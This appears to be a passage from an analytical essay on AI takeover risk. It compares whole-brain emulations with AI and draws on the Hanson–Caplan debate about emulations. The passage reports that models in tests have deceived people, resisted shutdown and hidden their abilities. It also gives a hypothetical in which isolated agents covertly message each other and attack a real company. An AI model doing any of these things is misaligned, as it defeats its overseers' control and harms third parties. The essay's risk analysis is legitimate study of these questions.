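Without the column for the uncopyable mind, the first two claims look the same, and so do the last two. Emulations show that the software features are enough for both of the first two, but not that a tireless nonhuman mind would also be enough for steady work, or that one accountant of any kind wouldn't bring down fees. The last two claims fail for emulations and hold for AI, so the rule correctly attributes the difference to the nonhuman mind. Only the last claim also needs copying, though, because a single mind can be tireless but a single worker with inhuman values can't do most of the world's work.

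Giving each feature a fixed weight doesn't solve the problem. Keeling considers a model of reasons in which a feature counts in favor of acting when it is present and equally against when it is absent, and we should act if the total is above zero. If two features have a weight of 1 each, the total is 2 when both are present, 0 when only one is and −2 when neither is. If a total of zero counts as a pass, either feature is always enough, and if it doesn't, both are always necessary. No single rule of this kind can handle both a case in which either feature is enough and a case in which both are needed. Keeling is writing about what people ought to do, but the same arithmetic applies to steady work and inhuman values.

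### When effects do add or multiply

Sometimes we can say how much each cause contributed to an effect. Sober (2010), in *Apportioning causal responsibility*, gives an example from classical physics, where it makes sense to ask whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity. Each force has its own law, so a physicist can calculate one without knowing the other.

The two effects can be separated when they shorten different parts of a research project. In the ten-year project with seven years of thinking and three years of waiting for experiments, an emulation that thinks ten times faster than a human finishes in 3.7 years, saving 6.3. If an uncopyable nonhuman scientist thinks at human speed but learns twice as much from each experiment, the waiting is halved and the project takes 8.5 years, saving 1.5. An AI with both advantages finishes in 2.2 years, saving 7.8,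 the sum of the other two savings. The savings add because speed shortens only the thinking and the better mind shortens only the waiting.

The result changes if we use the same figures to compare how many times faster the project goes. Speed alone makes it 2.7 times as fast and the better mind alone about 1.2 times. If these effects multiplied, the AI would be about 3.2 times as fast as a human, but it is 4.5 times as fast. Whether there is an interaction therefore depends on what we measure. Epidemiologists have had to be careful about this. Pearce and Greenland (2022), in *On the evolution of concepts*, define statistical interaction as a departure from the additivity that a particular kind of regression model assumes, and distinguish it from biological interaction.

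In simple calculations of output, the effects of copying and of a nonhuman mind usually multiply. If one lawyer drafts one contract a day, 100 copies of her draft 100. If a nonhuman mind needs half as long per contract, one instance drafts two a day and 100 instances draft 200. Copying multiplies output by 100 for either mind. Here we can work out the missing case from the other three, because we know that dividing up the contracts doesn't change how long each one takes. We don't know anything comparable about takeover, where there are strong reasons to expect the two effects to interact.

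### What the emulation can still establish

Some claims can be tested without the fourth case. The claim that copying is enough to push down an accountant's fees is about workers with human minds, so comparing humans with emulations tests it directly. The 14 points that the software features add to the risk from an ordinary American also come from this comparison. If that figure is right, software features make even a human mind considerably more dangerous, regardless of their effect on an alien mind.

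Claims about the effect of a nonhuman mind still hold if they are limited to minds that an owner can copy and speed up. Among those minds, replacing a human mind with a neural network raises the risk from 15% to 95%. The octopus case compared only minds with the software features, so the points it assigned to being nonhuman and to being artificial are also conditional.

For many purposes the condition is not a problem. Anyone who builds an advanced AI to sell will almost certainly be able to copy it, so a developer deciding how human-like to make it can use the comparison with an emulation. But the comparison doesn't show that 80 of the 94 points, or 85% of the danger, come from having a nonhuman mind, because the same method would attribute 99% of the danger to copying and speed if the AI were compared with an uncopyable mind.

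A government deciding whether to limit the number of copies needs that other comparison, which measures how much safer a nonhuman mind becomes when there are fewer copies of it. In the illustration, removing the software features lowers the risk by 14 points for an emulation and by 93 points for an AI, so an official who used the emulation figure for AI would badly underestimate the value of the limit.

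## How can anyone know what an emulation would do?

The takeover calculations used a 15% chance of catastrophe for emulations, which was one debater's gut feeling. Most judgments about emulations have no better source. Nobody can observe an emulation, so people either imagine being one or apply what psychologists and economists have learned about ordinary humans.

Imagining what an emulation would do is quick, but the answer depends on who imagines it. A reader who would hate to work for nothing will expect emulations to rebel, while one who loves her job may not. Both are picturing their present selves, which is a poor guide to how they would feel after 300 years in the same job. Theories of human behaviour look more dependable, because they draw on many people and other researchers can check them. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) uses them to describe a whole society of emulations.

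### Hanson's method

Hanson assumes that emulations are cheap and that nobody understands the brain well enough to reorganise it. Under these assumptions, an emulation has the same mental habits as the person it came from, so he argues that standard findings about people should apply to it too. For each topic, including work, friendship, war and religion, he asks what most specialists believe and works out what follows if people can be copied.

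The psychiatrist Scott Alexander quotes a typical passage from Hanson in *Book Review*, on his blog Slate Star Codex. Studies find that mental work lowers people's performance by about 0.1% a minute and that rest restores it by about 1% a minute. An hour's work therefore lowers performance by about 6%, which takes about six minutes of rest to restore. An emulated brain would tire in the same way, so Hanson expects owners to design many tasks to last about an hour and give them to copies that stop running when they finish.

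He reasons about personality in a similar way. Employers would copy the most productive people, and studies link productivity to certain traits. Emulations would therefore tend to be conscientious, extraverted, married and religious, and to get up early. They might work 12 hours a day. Most wages would go to about a thousand "clans", each containing all the copies of one person, and their members would be as exceptional as today's Olympic champions and heads of state.

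Some of these inferences are safer than others. The fatigue figures describe how a brain performs over an afternoon, and a faithful scan would preserve that. But if married people work better partly because somebody else cooks dinner, emulations would lose that part of the advantage, since they don't eat. Hanson also expects members of a clan to trust each other more than identical twins do, but nobody has observed a relationship like theirs. He doesn't claim much certainty. He expects his analysis to be useful for at least 30% of future situations if his main assumptions hold, and for at least 10% without that condition.

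### Caplan's docile servants

Hanson's colleague Bryan Caplan, also an economist, listed ten objections on Econlib in June 2016. The most important one for the comparison with AI concerns who gets copied. Hanson repeatedly argues that emulations will behave a certain way because people usually do, but he also expects owners to copy only a tiny, carefully chosen group. Caplan asked why owners wouldn't choose the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with hardly any private life who serve without complaint. Typical human behaviour would then be a bad guide to what emulations would do. In a shorter summary of his view, also on Econlib (2016), Caplan concluded that emulations would differ only modestly from other kinds of advanced AI.

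Caplan doesn't object to using what we know about some people to predict others. He thinks human nature has hardly changed, and he finds Shakespeare's characters more believable than those in modern fiction. But he told Hanson, who posted the answer in *My Questions For Bryan* on Overcoming Bias, that everything depends on which people get emulated and that no standard academic theory covers this.

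Caplan also expected emulations to be slaves. In *Robin's Turing Test* (Bet On It), he predicted that people would treat them worse than animals, more like characters in a video game. Employers today don't use pain because their workers would quit, but an emulation couldn't. Even Stalin's nuclear scientists worked under fear of execution, which Caplan called a powerful motivator. Docile slaves would be even more profitable, since their owners wouldn't have to spend money frightening them.

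Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850, yet we can still understand them by comparing them with ourselves. He thought the same would be true of emulations who were somewhat more submissive than modern workers. He argued that threats of pain seem to help only with routine physical labour, so the best guide to emulations is the few hundred most productive people alive today, who aren't motivated by pain. In *Caplan Debate Status* he added that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people to be emulated would either expect decent treatment or die against their will.

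The last argument protects emulations less than it seems to. A volunteer can expect decent treatment and be wrong, and the company that scanned her might later sell her emulation to a worse company.

Hanson thought docility hardly mattered to most of his book, and challenged Caplan to check five random pages. Caplan used a random number generator to pick them from the chapters on economics, organisation and sociology. In Bet On It's *Hanson's Predictions*, he judged Hanson to be about 80% wrong, having earlier said at least 90%. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson reviewed Caplan's comments and set aside four in which he thought Caplan had misread him, quibbled over a word or given no verdict. In the other 19, Caplan rejected Hanson's claims 12 times (63%). Six of those rejections depended on emulations being like robots, and the other six were about cities, innovation, computer security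 and who would own the wealth.

So hardly any of the disagreement on those pages was about how an ordinary person would behave as an emulation. A story about randomly chosen people, as in the checklist, avoids Caplan's main objection.

Choosing different people can reverse the verdict, though. Hanson hoped that emulations would treat ordinary humans as we treat retired people, whose property we generally respect. Caplan pointed out that fast emulations would live through thousands of years in one calendar year. If each generation had a 0.5% chance of seizing humanity's property, the chance over a hundred generations would be about 40%. Hanson answered that he had offered only a reasonable hope. After they debated in October 2016, Hanson commented on Econlib (2016) that he had meant to put the chance of emulations exterminating humans within a year at 30% at most. Caplan expected emulations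 to be harmless because their owners would select for docility.

### Alexander's drugged workers

Alexander accepts much of Hanson's picture but expects owners to alter the minds they copy. Hanson allows for a limited set of tweaks, some with effects like psychiatric drugs, and Alexander thinks a few of these would be enough to strip out most of what is human. An owner could apply a simulated stimulant only to the parts of a worker's brain that help her concentrate. She has no body for it to harm, and the owner could reload her from a backup if it damaged her mind. The owner could also take control of her reward centre, the circuits that make things feel good, so that she only ever wanted to think about her task. Alexander sees almost no interesting difference between an economy of such workers and one in which machines trade with each other and there are no people.

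In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that Alexander underrates how useful ordinary human habits are. Breaks make workers more productive, and this doesn't seem to depend much on how motivated they are. A wandering mind can notice problems that nobody assigned. Workers who focus only on the immediate task often lose out to colleagues who build relationships, and love and sex can help people build them. Hanson used Alexander as an example because he works full-time as a psychiatrist and also writes long essays. Hanson thought an emulation economy would want many copies of Alexander much as he is.

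This is a good reply about careers, but Hanson expects short-lived copies to do most of the work. A copy that exists for an hour to check one tax return has little need for office friendships, and its owner might prefer that its mind not wander.

| | Hanson | Caplan | Alexander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which people owners copy | The most productive | The most docile | The most productive |
| What owners change | A limited set of tweaks | Little, since docile people need no changing | Concentration, sexual desire and reward |
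| What the workers are like | Driven, sociable and often married | Obedient, with hardly any private life | Unable to think about anything but work |

All three men start with the same technology and a human brain. A writer who follows the checklist settles much of their dispute, but we would still need to know whether an ordinary, unaltered person would keep behaving in familiar ways in a situation so unlike any people have lived in.

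### Twins, slaves, soldiers and isolated crews

Some groups of people have lived with one or two of the conditions that emulations would face. Identical twins are the closest thing to copies, since they have nearly the same genes and usually the same upbringing. Hanson calls the members of a clan of copies "super-twins", who could ask each other for help at any time. But twins have led separate lives since birth, so neither has a claim to the other's marriage, while two copies of the accountant would both remember buying her house and marrying her husband. There would also be far more than two copies, perhaps competing for the same job. Twin studies can show how far people with the same genes and upbringing tend to agree, but not whether one copy would accept deletion because another survived.

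Slaves resemble emulations whose owners have all the power. The political scientist Chris Blattman (2014) summarises research suggesting that coercion depends on whether workers can escape it. Wages rose on Puerto Rican coffee farms in the nineteenth century when employers found it harder to use force, and armed groups were more likely to reward child soldiers who could run away. He also reproduces an unpublished graph from one American plantation, showing that slaves who were whipped more picked more cotton. This correlation doesn't prove that the whippings caused the extra work. But an emulation on a private server can't run away at all, so the research gives some support to Caplan's fear that emulations would be treated harshly.

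Other research on slavery is more favourable to Hanson. In the model in *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective* (Fenoaltea, 2009), masters rely on pain for work that needs effort, such as digging, and on ordinary rewards for work that needs care, such as accountancy. According to an Econlib article on American slavery, a skilled blacksmith cost 55% more than a prime field hand, while a disabled or unreliable slave could sell for up to 65% less. Owners evidently valued both skill and reliability, so we can't infer from these prices whether they would copy Hanson's high achievers or Caplan's docile servants. Even the basic history is disputed. In *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, Bradley Hansen (2016) thought Hanson had reviewed this literature too quickly and made some statements that were simply wrong.

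How often slaves rebelled is also a poor guide to how often emulations would. Caplan mentions that owners sent rebellious slaves to "breakers", who used force to make them obedient. An emulation's owner could instead restore it to its state before it first resisted, which no slave owner could do, and then make a thousand copies of the version that obeyed.

Soldiers learn to act alike and to risk death for a group, as the members of Shulman's superorganisms would. But a soldier going into battle usually hopes to survive, while a copy made for one day's work would know that it would not outlast the day. A soldier's comrades are also other people, with their own families and memories. An emulation's comrades might all be copies of the same person, which could make it more loyal to them or leave it feeling that none of them needed it.

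Crews on submarines, polar bases and space stations, who see the same few people for months, are the closest match for an emulation that thinks too fast to talk to anyone outside. But they are volunteers, and they generally know roughly when they will go home. The longest spaceflight by one person lasted about 14 months, which an emulation running at a thousand times human speed would live through in less than 11 hours.

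We can't predict what an emulation would do just by combining what we know about the four groups, because their conditions might interact. For example, long isolation could be much easier or much harder to bear in the company of a thousand copies of yourself.

### Language models as a middle case

Language models already exist, and companies can copy them, run them side by side and restart them, as they could with emulations. The models also learned from human writing. A researcher can put a model in the same situation 5,000 times and count how often it responds in each way, which she can't do with an imaginary emulation. Whether a model can stand in for a copied person depends on how human it is.

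Carlsmith collects evidence on both sides in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025). A model first learns to predict an enormous amount of human text, so it needs to grasp ideas such as honesty and helpfulness before its developers train it to behave well. This makes those ideas more likely to shape its motives. By contrast, evolution couldn't make our ancestors want to spread their genes as such, because they had no concept of a gene.

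Researchers who look inside models often find representations that people can recognise, but Carlsmith warns that these findings are heavily selected, because patterns that make sense to humans are easier to notice and report. He is also impressed that fairly simple training produces good behaviour that mostly carries over to new situations. He would expect this to be much harder if a model's mind were utterly alien.

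Models that misbehave have mostly done so for reasons a person can follow. In tests, they have deceived people, resisted being shut down or hidden their abilities. Usually they were trying to finish a task, be helpful or prevent harm, or had slipped into playing a different character. Some may have acquired a drive to survive. Carlsmith knew of no especially worrying case in which a model had rebelled to pursue a strange long-term goal, though he added that this could change fast. In another experiment, researchers trained a model to write flawed code, and it began behaving badly in unrelated conversations, as if it had taken on the personality of someone who would write such code.

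There is also evidence that AI models' motives are not human-like. A model can understand honesty without caring about it, just as a con artist can. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, published the private reasoning of a model considering whether to cheat, and parts of it were odd phrases repeated over and over. Carlsmith thinks the meaning of this reasoning is an open question, but it gave him the impression of a strange mind. He finds it quite plausible that we would find the motives of today's models alien if we really understood them, and that the models would behave in alien ways in many realistic situations. The test of nine models against panels of human annotators showed that the models' mistakes already differ from ours.

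He adds that we should judge how human-like a model is by its overall behaviour, because human behaviour also comes from a tangle of drives. This makes sense for someone deciding whether an AI is safe to use. It is less help to someone who wants a substitute for an emulation and needs to know what a human mind would do in situations no human has faced. A model that behaves like a person in familiar situations may behave differently from a person in those.

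Another problem is that a language model may calmly accept deletion because its developers rewarded it during training for accepting correction, which wouldn't tell us how the accountant would react. Language models therefore can't replace emulations in the step that adds copying and speed to a human mind, but they could help with the next step, from an emulation to an AI. Some game-playing programs learned only by playing against themselves, without human writing or examples. Comparing a language model with an equally capable AI that learned this way would help show how much difference human text makes. No such AI exists yet, so we would have to partly imagine this comparison too.

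### Could a model teach us what an emulation would?

The researcher whose 2026 post priced an emulation at about $40,000 an hour doubts that anyone needs one to study human values. Language models have already learned a rich model of our values and moral reasoning from human writing. Psychologists can also interview, survey and run experiments on living people without slicing up their brains. A single emulation might be unrepresentative, so researchers would have to scan many people to learn what humans generally care about. The researcher concedes that emulations might add something, but expects the benefit to be small during the transition to advanced AI.

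This is persuasive for questions that people have often written about, such as whether it's wrong to break a promise, but much less so for the questions that make emulations interesting. Nobody has written from experience about sharing a husband with a thousand copies of herself. A model asked how a woman in that situation would feel would have to draw on fiction, reports from people in other situations and perhaps the arguments of Hanson and Caplan. It might produce a convincing answer, as the model trained on a diary would, but researchers couldn't check it without an emulation.

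The same post questions whether even a perfect emulation would remain trustworthy in circumstances so unlike ordinary life. It also points out that we can see much more of what happens inside a language model than inside a person. This visibility is a good reason to prefer models for many jobs, but it doesn't make them evidence about people.

### What a large group of AI agents could show

Researchers can also watch large groups of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. Suppose a developer tests the hacking skills of 1,000 agents that run the same model and are meant to work in isolation. The agents find a way to exchange messages, and 600 of them join an attack on a real company's computers.

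The developer would then know what many instances of one AI did together, which it couldn't learn from a story about emulations. But it wouldn't know whether 1,000 copies of a human hacker would have done the same. Fear of prison or sympathy for the company's staff might stop her. If she was willing to attack, though, nearly all her copies might join in, because they would start with the same character and reasons. Her education would also differ from the AI's, since developers train models by rewarding them for success on huge numbers of tasks.

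The developer could give the same test to 1,000 human hackers, but they would be different people working at human speed, and none could be restarted. If only 50 joined an attack, the difference might be due to their human minds, or equally to their being strangers to one another or having less time to plan. Separating these explanations would require testing copies of one human hacker, which nobody can do.
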